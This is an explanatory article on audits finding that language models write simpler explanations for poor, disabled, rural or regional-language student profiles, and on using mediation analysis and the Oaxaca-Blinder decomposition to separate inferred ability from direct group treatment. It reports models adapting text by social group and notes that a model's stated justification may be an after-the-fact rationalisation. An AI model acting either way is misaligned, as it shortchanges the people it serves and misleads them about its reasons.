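# Why language models give marginalised students simpler explanations: inferred ability, direct group treatment and the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

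## The question: two routes from a student's profile to a simpler explanation

Large language models adapt their explanations to the prompt's description of the reader. Researchers audit this by repeatedly giving a model the same problem and changing only the description of the student. In several models, they have found simpler explanations for students described as poor, disabled, rural or taught in a regional language. The cause is harder to establish. A model may infer that such a student is less able and simplify for that reason, or the description may change the writing in some way unrelated to ability. Economists who study wage gaps face a similar problem, and one of their standard tools, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, divides a gap between two groups into a part associated with measured differences between them and a remainder. This method might separate the two causes of simpler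 explanations, if its assumptions hold for a language model.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) includes two explanations of the same problem from India's engineering entrance examination. A filament lamp and a capacitor are connected in series across a 200-volt supply, the lamp consumes 500 watts with 100 volts across it, and the student has to find the phase angle between the current and the supply voltage. Qwen 2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote one explanation for each of two invented students. One is an able-bodied, high-income man from a big city who attends an Indian Institute of Technology, one of the country's most selective colleges. The other is a disabled, low-income man from a rural area who belongs to a Scheduled Tribe (an official category of disadvantaged communities) and attends a state government college.

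Neither profile contains a mark, a test score or a past answer. The explanation for the student at the elite institute assumes "a solid understanding of basic physics concepts" and goes straight to the calculation. It scored 18.66 on a scale of US school years, which is postgraduate level. The explanation for the rural student begins by offering simple language and a link to "everyday experiences", then defines the lamp, the capacitor, power and phase angle before calculating anything. It scored 8.42. This pair is extreme, as Gupta and colleagues report a headline gap of only 2.55 school years between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles.

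### The causal diagram

The *group cue* is the part of the prompt that states or signals the student's social group. *Inferred ability* is the model's estimate of what the student can understand. It is distinct from actual ability, which the students don't have because they are invented. The group cue can affect the explanation by two routes. In the *ability route*, the cue affects inferred ability, which then affects the explanation. In the *direct route*, the cue affects the explanation without going through inferred ability.

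In this diagram inferred ability is a *mediator*, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as a variable on the pathway between a cause and an outcome. The cause changes the mediator, and the mediator changes the outcome. The ability route would have no effect if either step were missing. This would happen if the model rated the rural student lower but wrote the same text for both students, or if it fitted every text to its estimate of ability but rated the two students alike.

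The ability route has a human counterpart, since adults use shorter sentences and more common words with small children. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, cite that habit as one reason to expect something similar in language models. In their diagram, which is much like the one above, details about a user affect an expertise score, and the score affects the reading level of the answer. They compute the score from the model's internal activations. They treat profession, education and being an adult or a child as relevant to expertise, and race, gender and socioeconomic status as irrelevant. They look for bias in both the score and the answer, because the score can differ between groups while the reading level stays the same.

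### What "direct" covers

"Direct" means only "not through inferred ability". *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* likewise defines a direct effect as the effect through all pathways that do not involve the mediator. A direct effect may involve several mechanisms, and it need not reflect hostility to a group.

*Private schooling and admission to medicine*, a study of human decisions, illustrates how much that label can cover. It split the advantage of private schooling into a part that ran through applicants' exam scores and a direct part. The direct effect was 0.079 and the effect through exam scores was 0.008, with a confidence interval for the smaller figure that included zero. Nearly all of the advantage was therefore direct, and the analysis could not identify its source. The paper presumes that it has to do with how applicants from private schools navigate the admissions process.

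A model might simplify an explanation because it assumes the student's English is weak. For example, it might shorten its sentences for a student from a Hindi-medium school, because Hindi-medium schooling is associated with slower reading in English, while rating the student's physics as highly as anyone's. This assumption belongs to the direct route if inferred ability means command of the subject, but to the ability route if a researcher measures ability by asking the model how well the student would follow a text in English. The circuit example can't clarify this, because Gupta and colleagues describe the rural student as English-medium in the printed profile and as Hindi-medium in the caption.

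In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) report that models make a cruder assumption about language. They described each student to several models in English, using a single label. The models often replied in Spanish when the label was "Hispanic" and in English for every other label, which they could do without estimating the student's ability.

A model may also imitate text from its training data that people wrote for or about the student's group. GPT-4o told a Christian student that plumbing is a way of looking after resources God has given, which is hard to read as a judgement about what the student could follow. A model may likewise relate problems to rural life whenever the student is rural. Everyday comparisons tend to use short, common words, so they can make the text simpler without simplifying the physics.

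The output alone often doesn't reveal which route produced it. In another of Weissburg and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student through a swap of apples for oranges, and to a high-income student through international business and investments. The model may have rated the low-income student as less able and chosen an easier example to match, or it may simply have learned to associate low income with small trades from its training text. The elite student's circuit explanation cites his background as grounds for assuming knowledge, but this is weak evidence of the route, since a stated reason is itself part of the output and may not have caused the rest.

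### Two meanings of "proxy"

Researchers on this subject use the word "proxy" for two different relations, sometimes within one paper. Gupta and colleagues object to models that rely on social identity "as a proxy for ability". In that case the group cue stands in for the student's ability, which the prompt leaves out, so the whole process lies on the ability route. Gupta and colleagues also call English-medium schooling a proxy for social privilege in India, because access to it varies with income, caste and family background. Here one attribute stands in for another, and neither is a measure of ability.

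Scholars of discrimination usually use "proxy" to refer to a relation between attributes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity in a city with segregated neighbourhoods. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes a feature that could predict a protected attribute from one that a model actually uses that way, and generally reserves the term "proxy discrimination" for actual use.

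In American profiles, naming a historically Black college signals race even if the profile never states it. If a student with such a profile gets a simpler explanation, the model may be responding to race, to the college's prestige, or to both. Knowing which of these the model responds to would not tell us the route. Race, for example, could lower the ability the model infers or could change the writing directly.

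### Grade level

To compare explanations at all, auditors need a number for how simple each one is. Most of them use *grade level*, a readability score in US school years that depends on the length of words and sentences. The best-known version is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"The lamp resists the current" has five words and seven syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59, or 2.9. "The filament provides resistance to the current" has seven words and thirteen syllables, and scores 9.1. The two sentences state roughly the same fact, but their scores differ by about six grades. A hard idea can also score very low. "Mass bends space", a fair summary of general relativity, scores −2.6.

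Gupta et al. and Weissburg et al. average this formula with two others, the Gunning Fog and Coleman-Liau indices, which also combine sentence length with word length. The average is steadier than any one score but misses the same things.

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues built the formula for the US Navy from a narrow set of readers and texts, in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel a reading test and then passages from Navy training manuals, eighteen in all, with every fifth word missing. Each passage was assigned the grade at which half of the readers could supply at least 35 percent of the missing words. A regression of those grades on sentence length and syllables per word produced the formula's three constants. Kincaid and colleagues put the accuracy of readability formulas at about one grade level, but their table includes much larger errors.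 A passage on rope construction tested at grade 16.1 but the formula gave it 11.8, while a passage on when to salute tested at grade 5.8 and the formula gave it 9.3. An audit averages over hundreds or thousands of explanations, so such errors do little harm as long as they fall equally on every group.

The formula's omissions are more troubling, because they may not affect all groups of students equally. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) points out that classic readability formulas are insensitive to syntactic depth, coherence and density of meaning. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that widely used scores predict ease of reading poorly, and that word length or word frequency alone predicts it better.

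*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons people gave for judging GPT-4's explanations as fit for elementary school, high school or graduate students. People mentioned wording most often, but they also mentioned analogies, especially when they judged a text elementary, and the topic's place in the curriculum when they judged it more advanced. The rank correlation between the Flesch grade score and human judgement on these explanations was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best alternative, a language model prompted to rate difficulty, reached only 0.53.

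The two circuit explanations are more than ten grade levels apart, although they share a method and a mistake. Both find the current in the same way, then wrongly calculate the capacitor's voltage by subtracting 100 from 200. The two voltages peak at different moments and do not simply add up, so the capacitor has about 173 volts across it. Some of the gap in grade level may be an artefact of layout. Each text opens with a sentence of more than 35 words about the student, but the elite student's text then turns to lines of equations, which have no full stops and which software may count as one very long sentence. The other student's text turns to short definitions. It also reached the limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) that Gupta and colleagues had set, and broke off before the phase angle. This omission is probably the worst difference for the student, and grade level does not measure it.

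Dividing grade-level gaps between the two routes could also understate the ability route, because grade level measures wording. A model that assumes weak English will change its wording, but one that assumes weak physics may leave out the complex numbers and keep its sentences the same, which would hardly change the grade level.

### The wage-gap analogy and the choice of repair

Suppose that women in some occupation earn less than men and also have, on average, fewer years of experience. An economist can estimate how much of the wage gap is associated with the difference in experience. This is the explained component, and the rest is the unexplained component. For a language model's explanations, grade level replaces the wage and inferred ability replaces experience. The explained component would then correspond to the ability route and the unexplained component to the direct route. One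 advantage over the wage case is that researchers can change the group cue in a prompt at will, which they can't do with a worker's sex. However, inferred ability is harder to measure than experience, which is on record. Researchers have to prompt the model for it or find it in the model's internals.

The two routes need different remedies. If a model simplifies its explanations because it infers lower ability, the remedy is to give it better evidence about the student. A tutoring system with a record of last week's answers has less need to estimate ability from income. Fuentes and Mueller found some support for this in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tested, where naming the user's occupation generally narrowed the differences in reading level between groups.

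The same evidence would have little effect on the direct route. A student from a Hindi-medium school with excellent marks in physics could still get short sentences, because the marks don't measure English. The developer would instead have to ask which language and reading level the student prefers, or instruct the model not to base its examples on the student's background.

Deleting the group cue would close both routes, but it is hard to do thoroughly because, as Weissburg and colleagues note, models can infer protected attributes from names, school postcodes and language. Sometimes it would also be a mistake, since a tutor for a blind student needs to know not to rely on a diagram. Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational systems offer explanations at several levels and let the learner choose. This should help whichever route is responsible, provided that students can tell which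 level they need.

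## What audits of explanations have found

The two circuit explanations come from a much larger audit, which Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) first released as *Language, Caste, and Context* and then revised as *Compounding Disadvantage*. They wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States. An Indian profile gives the student's caste, college, location, language of schooling, school board, gender, income and, in the revised version, whether the student is disabled. An American profile has race in place of caste, and type of school in place of board and language. They gave every profile to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

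Each model did two tasks. In the choice task, it was given five maths problems with solutions, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, and picked the one that best suited the student. In the writing task, it explained a given problem to the student. Every student got the same problems, 21 from competition mathematics and 50 from India's engineering entrance examination. This gave 2,100 explanations of competition problems and 5,000 of entrance examination problems for each model and country, or 56,800 explanations in all.

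The model is prompted to write an explanation that fits "the student's experience and prior knowledge" and suits the student's "background and learning level". Because the profiles include no marks or past answers, a model that follows this instruction has to guess the student's knowledge and level from the group cue, which is the ability route. The word "background" also gives the model a reason to adapt its examples to where the student comes from, which belongs to the direct route. The gaps might be smaller if a student just asked a question and mentioned a home town in passing.

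### Results by attribute

Gupta and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, and 209 of their 928 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the largest significant gap in average grade level for each attribute in the writing task.

| Attribute | Model and profiles | More complex | Simpler | Gap in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Qwen 2.5, US | High, 12.78 | Low, 10.99 | 1.79 |
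| College | Qwen 2.5, US | Ivy League, 12.97 | Private, 11.25 | 1.72 |
| Location | Qwen 2.5, India | Metropolitan, 12.40 | Smaller city, 11.48 | 0.92 |
| Race | Qwen 2.5, US | White, 12.31 | Hispanic, 11.54 | 0.77 |
| Disability | GPT-4o-mini, US | Able-bodied, 11.33 | Disabled, 10.57 | 0.76 |
| Gender | Qwen 2.5, India | Male, 11.25 | Non-binary, 10.50 | 0.75 |
| Language of schooling | Qwen 2.5, India | English, 12.12 | Hindi or regional, 11.49 | 0.63 |
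| Caste | Qwen 2.5, India | Other Backward Classes, 11.27 | Scheduled Castes, 10.68 | 0.59 |

Most gaps are smaller than these. Gupta and colleagues report income effects of d = 0.21 to 0.81, where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At the lower end, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade level 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. Their full results span a wider range, with the largest income effect, d = 1.11, in the choice task when Qwen answered as the American student. It chose an average level of 2.80 as a high-income student and 1.42 as a low-income one. Income had a significant effect in all four models, but in GPT-OSS-20B only for Indian students.

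The largest effect for disability was d = 0.38, in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-OSS-20B instead wrote more complex explanations for disabled students, by 0.3 to 0.4 grades, in both countries and on both sets of problems. Qwen did the same, to a lesser extent, on the Indian examination problems. Gupta and colleagues attributed GPT-OSS-20B's reversal to its training on mathematical reasoning, but they did not test this. The model also wrote its simplest explanations of the examination problems for White Americans, so the reversal isn't confined to disability.

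A higher score for disabled students does not necessarily mean that the model rated them as more able. Its sentences would probably get longer, for example, if it described a diagram in words for a student who might not see it. A model might also write more simply for disabled readers because guides to accessible writing recommend plain language. Both would be direct effects. The profiles describe students only as "disabled", without naming the disability, so the model could adapt its explanation to many different ones.

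Gupta and colleagues conclude that caste and race have no significant effect in most conditions. This is roughly right for caste, but Qwen's explanations of the examination problems differed significantly in ten of the fifteen comparisons between American racial groups. The order of the groups does not easily fit a simple ranking by disadvantage. Native American students received explanations as complex as those for White students, and more complex than those for Asian, Black and Hispanic students. In India, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote more complex text for students from the Other Backward Classes, a broad official category of disadvantaged castes, than for students in the General category, which covers those outside the officially disadvantaged groups. The first version of the paper associated higher caste with more complex explanations, but the revised version omits this claim.

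The significance tests deserve some caution because they treat 5,000 explanations as independent, although these come from only 100 profiles. For example, only 24 Indian profiles name a state government college. If those students also happened to be poorer or more rural than the rest, part of the college gap would be due to income or location.

### How large the gap is

In the discussion section of their revised paper, Gupta and colleagues report gaps larger than the headline 2.55 grades. They write that students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology who attended Hindi-medium or regional-medium schools get explanations 2.62 to 2.64 grades simpler than their English-medium peers do. The average gaps in the table are much smaller, and the widest for language of schooling is 0.63.

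Two other statements about language in the paper conflict with its data. Gupta and colleagues call language the strongest predictor of complexity, but it had a significant effect on the explanations of only two models, Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B. They also write that on the Indian maths problems, the most complex tenth of explanations all went to English-medium students. But in their list of the highest scores, the most complex explanation from each of those two models went to a student from a Hindi-medium or regional-medium school.

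Disadvantages mostly added together in a further experiment with GPT-4o-mini, in which Gupta and colleagues combined gender, college, income, caste and disability. This gives little support to the claim that they compound "non-additively". Able-bodied high-income students got explanations at grade 11.33 and disabled low-income students at grade 9.87, a gap of 1.46. Low income alone lowered the grade by 0.68 and disability alone by 0.63, so the separate effects account for 1.31 of the gap and the combination for only 0.15. College and income together had slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

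One apparent exception is the gap between able-bodied and disabled students from Scheduled Tribes, which at 1.06 grades was the largest for any caste group. The gap was this large partly because able-bodied students from Scheduled Tribes received relatively complex explanations, averaging grade 11.18, compared with 11.02 for able-bodied students in the General category.

### What the circuit explanations suggest about the routes

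The elite student's explanation describes him as probably knowing complex numbers, trigonometry and calculus as well as basic physics. Because this is an estimate of what he knows, it suggests that inferred ability affects how complex the explanation is.

The explanation for the rural student contains no such estimate. Its stated aim is to be "accessible and relevant to a student from a rural area". A model might make an explanation accessible because it has inferred that the student is weak in physics or in English. Relevance and the promised everyday experiences concern his surroundings, which suggests the direct route, though the printed text never reaches an everyday example. The explanation also defines a lamp and a capacitor, which suggests the ability route, since there is little reason to define a capacitor for a college student unless he may not know what it is.

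Income, tribe or disability may have affected the explanations, even though neither explanation mentions them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues on models that reason step by step before answering. They found that when a model's answer was based on a stereotype, its reasoning often justified the answer without mentioning the feature that had influenced it.

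Qwen's explanation for the rural student refers to his "English-medium education", so the caption must be wrong about his schooling, and Hindi-medium schooling can't be the reason for the simple language. The two students differ in disability, location, income, caste, college and school board, and a single pair can't show which of these mattered.

The pair is also not typical. Qwen's explanations of the examination problems for Indian students averaged grade 11.88, with a standard deviation of 2.51. The elite student's text is 2.7 standard deviations above that average, and the rural student's is 1.4 below it.

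The 512-token limit may also account for part of the measured gap. If a model begins with definitions, the limit may cut it off before it reaches the equations, so the grade level reflects only the introductory prose. Researchers could check this by removing the limit or by scoring the same step of the solution in every explanation.

### Identity as a "proxy" for capability

Gupta and colleagues write in the abstract of their paper's first version that models give simpler explanations to Hindi-medium students and to students at historically Black colleges, "treating these as proxies for lower capability". Their evidence is that the explanations differ, but they would also differ if the models were responding only to the student's group and not to an inferred ability.

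The results for historically Black colleges are weak evidence of a penalty specific to those colleges. On the examination problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations at grade level 10.89 for their students and 11.49 for Ivy League students. But community college students got 10.98, and students at private colleges outside the Ivy League got 10.51. GPT-4o and Qwen show much the same pattern. These models seem to single out Ivy League students for more complex explanations and to treat students at historically Black colleges much like those at other colleges outside the Ivy League.

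Gupta and colleagues also rank the attributes by importance using SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 for dividing a prediction among its inputs. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

For example, the grade is 11.33 for the able-bodied high-income student and 9.87 for the disabled low-income student, a gap of 1.46. If income changes first, it lowers the grade by 0.68, and disability then lowers it by another 0.78. If disability changes first, it lowers the grade by 0.63, and income then lowers it by 0.83. Averaging over the two orders attributes 0.76 of the gap to income and 0.70 to disability. SHAP uses the same principle but normally starts from the average prediction rather than one chosen profile.

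The SHAP calculation does not use inferred ability. GPT-4o-mini might simplify for low-income students only because it rates them as less able, or it might rate them as highly as other students and simplify because its training text associates poverty with plain language. Income's share would be 0.76 in both cases, as long as the average grade levels were the same. SHAP divides a gap among attributes, whereas mediation analysis divides one attribute's effect between routes, here inferred ability and direct group treatment. Mediation analysis would require a measure of inferred ability for each student, and the audit has none unless the choice task can serve as one.

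There is some reason to doubt that it can, at least for GPT-OSS-20B, whose choices averaged about 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.4, close to what random picks from five levels would produce. The four models also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that all four share similar patterns of bias.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues can't show that caste operates "through correlated attributes such as medium of instruction and college tier", though they write that their SHAP analysis shows this. Caste could plausibly work this way in Indian society, where it affects which schools and colleges people attend. In the experiment, the researchers wrote each attribute into the profile themselves. Changing a student's caste from General to Scheduled Caste doesn't change the college, so caste can't affect the explanation that way.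 Any correlation between the two comes from which profiles the researchers happened to sample. Medium of instruction was also not among the five attributes in the experiment they analysed with SHAP.

### Other audits

Weissburg and colleagues had earlier used almost the same prompt with nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested 27 labels, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled", one at a time, so that no other attribute could be mixed up with the one under test. The over 17,000 explanations mentioned in their abstract are ready-made texts that the models chose from, not texts that the models wrote for particular students. The writing task covered 207 subjects, from science and law to sports and trade skills.

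Their overall pattern resembles that of Gupta and colleagues, with the largest differences for income and disability and the smallest for race and gender. But the ranking depends on how they scale the scores. Their formula subtracts the average across a set of groups and divides by the standard deviation within the set. If this is the standard deviation of the group averages, as printed, the scores don't reflect the size of the gap. Two groups at grades 10.0 and 10.1 would get scores of −1 and +1, and so would two groups at grades 8 and 12.

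Weissburg and colleagues also described some students only as "beginner", "average" or "expert". The grade level of GPT-4o's explanations rose in that order. This supports the second step of the ability route, because it shows that the model adjusts its writing to a student's stated ability.

In the choice task, several models chose unexpectedly low levels for "expert" and "high-income" students. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to justify these choices, it replied that advanced students are best served by high-level explanations, apparently meaning general overviews. It did not describe students with any other low-scoring label as advanced. GPT-4o thus appears to have taken the first step, from group to inferred ability, by treating high income as a sign of ability. However, this explanation came after the choices and may have been invented to fit them.

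Other results are harder to explain with a single estimate of ability. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave disabled students harder texts than able-bodied ones, but when it wrote its own explanations, it gave them easier ones. The direction of the gap between male and female students also changed between the tasks. If GPT-4o formed one estimate of a disabled student's ability and matched every text to it, the gap should have the same direction in both tasks. Either the estimate varies with the task, or something other than estimated ability affects the difficulty of the text in at least one task.

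Veldanda asked newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to justify a decision already made about a job applicant, patient, borrower or defendant. Each of 80 scenarios came in two versions that differed only in the person's demographic attributes, usually signalled by a name. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations. The two explanations in a pair differed by 2.03 grades on average, with a median of 1.29. The prompt did not ask the models to fit the explanation to anyone's knowledge, so there is less reason to suspect inferred ability as the cause of these differences than in the student audits.

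These differences may not reflect group membership at all. Veldanda measured the absolute difference in grade level within each pair and tested whether it was greater than zero. Almost any two texts differ somewhat in grade level, so this test would probably also find a "disparity" between two White men with different names. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the 2.03 grades is ordinary variation in wording. Veldanda also reports signed differences between groups, and found no uniform pattern of disadvantage.

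Veldanda also tried instructing the two models with the largest disparities, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in style, including grade level. Veldanda takes this as a sign that the inequality is rooted in pretraining. But if the differences are mostly ordinary variation, an instruction to be fair would not reduce them either. Ordinary variation is also another reason not to rely on single pairs like the circuit explanations, since two texts can easily differ by one or two grades when little more than a name has changed.

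## How the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition splits a gap

An average gap between two groups of students is less affected by such variation than a comparison of a single pair, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from inferred ability or direct group treatment either. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition needs a measure of each student's inferred ability to divide the gap between the two.

The idea comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a method for comparing the death rates of two populations in 1955. One population may have a higher rate because more of its people are old, or because its people die more often at any given age. Kitagawa split the difference in rates into these two parts. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each arrived at a regression version, without knowing of Kitagawa's work or of each other's. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials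 in Urban Labor Markets*, used it to estimate how much wage discrimination women faced in the United States.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone died, and every characteristic is divided into categories, such as age bands. Grade level is continuous, so an audit of explanations needs the regression-based Oaxaca-Blinder method.

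### From two regression lines to two components

Suppose that researchers ask a model to rate the ability of each student from 1 to 10, and then to write the student an explanation. Call the rating M and the grade level of the explanation Y. The researchers fit one regression line to the privileged profiles and another to the marginalised profiles, and get these (invented) results:

| Profiles | Regression line | Mean M | Mean Y |
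|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Y = 4 + 1.0M | 7 | 11 |
| Marginalised | Y = 4.6 + 0.8M | 5.5 | 9 |

Each extra point of inferred ability raises the text's reading level by one grade for privileged students and by 0.8 of a grade for marginalised ones. A least-squares line always passes through its group's means, so putting a group's mean M into its line gives that group's mean Y. The gap to divide is 11 − 9 = 2.0 grades.

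In general terms, let a be the intercept of a line, b its slope and M the group's mean inferred ability, with 1 for the privileged group and 2 for the marginalised group. The gap is then:

gap = (a₁ + b₁M₁) − (a₂ + b₂M₂)

Intercept, slope and inferred ability all differ between the groups, so the formula doesn't yet separate anything. The trick is to introduce a hypothetical average, a₁ + b₁M₂. This is the grade level that marginalised students would get if they kept their own ability ratings but the model turned ratings into text as it does for privileged students. In the example it is 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. Subtracting this quantity from the first bracket and adding it back gives the two-part formula:

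gap = b₁(M₁ − M₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)M₂]

The first term is the explained component, the drop from 11 to 9.5, or 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 grades. The term in square brackets is the unexplained component, the drop from 9.5 to 9, or 0.5 grades. It is the sum of −0.6 from the intercepts and 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 from the slopes. Three quarters of the gap is therefore associated with the difference in inferred ability.

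"Explained" here has a statistical meaning. The formula requires no assumption about what causes what, and *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026) contrasts it with mediation analysis on this point. The 1.5 grades measure the ability route only if further conditions hold.

The unexplained component is the difference that remains between students whom the model rates equally. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, warns that it also captures the effects of variables missing from the regression. If a model shortens its sentences because it assumes that a student's English is weak, and M measures only physics, the shortening is counted in the unexplained 0.5. If M measures ability badly, some of the effect of ability is counted there too.

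The formula can include more than one characteristic, and the explained component is then the sum of one term for each. An auditor could ask the model to rate the student's physics and English separately, so that the assumptions about each would have their own terms. This would help with the Hindi-medium student, whose simpler text might come from either assumption.

Jann shows that dividing the unexplained component between intercepts and slopes gives results that depend on where the scale of M begins. The intercepts therefore can't be read simply as plain favouritism, or the slopes as unequal rewards for ability. On the scale from 1 to 10, the intercepts contribute −0.6 and the slopes 1.1. If the researchers subtract 5 from every rating, the lines become Y = 9 + 1.0M and Y = 8.6 + 0.8M, and the mean for marginalised students becomes 0.5. The intercepts now contribute 0.4 and the slopes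 0.1. The total is still 0.5, but the apparent favouritism has changed direction for the same students and texts.

The part of the unexplained gap assigned to a categorical variable also depends on which category serves as the baseline. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, decomposed a gap of 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) between the salaries of male and female professors in the United States. Differences in qualifications explained 17.6 points and left 9.0 unexplained. The part of the unexplained gap assigned to type of degree was −19.3 points when the baseline was professors without an advanced degree, and −1.1 points when it was those with a PhD.

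The two main components do not have this weakness. Adding the same number to every rating of M changes both means equally, so their difference stays at 1.5. If the researchers double every rating, the difference doubles and the slope halves, so their product stays the same. This matters for an audit because a model's ability ratings have no natural zero or unit. But the components are only protected against shifting and stretching the scale, and a scale that crowds the ablest students together at 10 could change the result.

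### The three-part version

Suppose the researchers start from the marginalised students' average grade level of 9 and make one change at a time. Raising the students' mean inferred ability from 5.5 to 7 while keeping the marginalised line increases grade level to 4.6 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.2, a gain of 1.2. Keeping inferred ability at 5.5 and switching to the privileged line increases it to 9.5, a gain of 0.5. Making both changes increases it to 11, a gain of 2.0, which is 0.3 more than the sum of the separate gains.

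The extra 0.3 arises because the students have gained 1.5 points of inferred ability and each point is worth 0.2 grades more on the privileged line. The three-part formula gives this interaction a term of its own:

gap = b₂(M₁ − M₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)M₂] + (b₁ − b₂)(M₁ − M₂)

The three terms are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In the two-part formula, the explained component was 1.5 because it included the interaction of 0.3 along with the 1.2. Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari (2021), in *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method*, suggest the three-part version for anyone who wants the explained component without the interaction.

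But the 1.2 is no more neutral than the 1.5, because it depends on starting from the marginalised group. Jann also gives the reverse version, which starts from the privileged group. Its terms are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3. The three-part formula separates out the overlap, but it does not determine which component the overlap belongs to.

### Why the reference group matters

The two-part formula above valued the difference in inferred ability at the privileged group's slope, which makes the privileged group the reference group. An auditor could equally use the marginalised group's slope:

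gap = b₂(M₁ − M₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)M₁]

The explained component is now 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the unexplained component is −0.6 + 0.2 × 7 = 0.8. The share of the gap that inferred ability explains has fallen from 75 to 60 percent because the interaction of 0.3 is now counted in the unexplained component. Economists call this dependence on the choice of reference coefficients the index number problem.

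The two answers differ because the unexplained component is the vertical distance between the lines, and the lines are not parallel. With the privileged group as reference, the formula measures this distance at the marginalised students' mean rating of 5.5, where it is 0.5 grades. With the marginalised group as reference, it measures the distance at the privileged students' mean rating of 7, where it is 0.8 grades.

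For an auditor concerned with the typical marginalised student, 0.5 is more relevant because it compares that student with a privileged student of the same rating. The 0.8 is closer to what a marginalised student loses when the model does recognise high ability. At a rating of 9, the loss would be 1.2 grades. The unexplained part would therefore affect the marginalised students rated most able the most. Neither average shows this, but readers could see it if the auditor published the two lines as well as the components.

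Authors do not label the choice consistently. In an example from *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, published by the German labour economics institute IZA, employers pay men $2 for each year of education and women $1, and men average 14 years to women's 12. The gap is $16. Valuing the two extra years at the women's rate explains $2 of it, and valuing them at the men's rate explains $4. IZA says the first calculation uses men as the reference group, whereas Oaxaca would say it takes the women's wage structure as the norm. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which group's rate each one used.

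Wage economists have often tried to choose the reference by asking how employers would pay everyone if there were no discrimination. The men's line is the right reference if employers pay men fairly and underpay women, and the women's line is right if they pay women fairly and overpay men. Both could be happening at once, so some economists have preferred a compromise, such as the average of the two slopes. In the example, the average slope is 0.9, which gives 1.35 explained and 0.65 unexplained.

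Another compromise is to fit a single line to both groups together, but differences that come from group membership can then be attributed to inferred ability. Suppose the two groups are the same size and inferred ability has a variance of 1 in each. The pooled line then has a slope of about 1.06, steeper than either group's own line, and the explained component rises to 1.58. The slope is too steep because the line runs from a cluster of low-rated students with simple texts to a cluster of high-rated students with complex ones, and the regression attributes all of that rise to ability. Jann recommends adding a variable for group membership to the pooled regression, which brings the slope back to 0.9 in this case.

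Researchers cannot observe wages in an economy without discrimination, but they can easily give a chatbot profiles without any group cue. Weissburg and colleagues came close to this when they described some students only as beginners, average or experts. A line fitted to such profiles could serve as the reference. It might not be neutral, because the model may still respond as if the student had a typical background, perhaps that of an affluent English speaker.

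A third line would also show which group the model treats unusually. If the line were Y = 4.3 + 0.9M, privileged students would get texts 0.4 grades more complex than it predicts for their ratings, and marginalised students would get texts 0.25 grades simpler. Oaxaca similarly distinguishes favouritism towards one group from discrimination against the other in wages. The distinction would be useful for GPT-4o-mini, which seemed to single out Ivy League students for complex explanations more than it penalised students from any particular college.

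### When the choice reverses the conclusion

In the example, the choice of reference changes the size of the components but not their direction. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested whether it can also change their direction. They used the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients to decompose the gap between men's and women's rates of death in hospital. The characteristics were age, type of unit and four measurements at admission, including heart rate and temperature. They decomposed the gap twice in each of 139 subsets of the patients, once with each sex as the reference.

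With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets. This happened more often with more flexible methods, in 62 subsets with a small neural network and 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that makes predictions from tables of data.

Many of these reversals may be noise. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5 percent level, even though Quintero and colleagues counted a reversal as significant if just one of the two estimates was clearly different from zero. Also, 100 of the subsets are random samples from the same patients, so they overlap heavily. Reversals do happen in real data, but these counts are a poor guide to how often a new study would find one.

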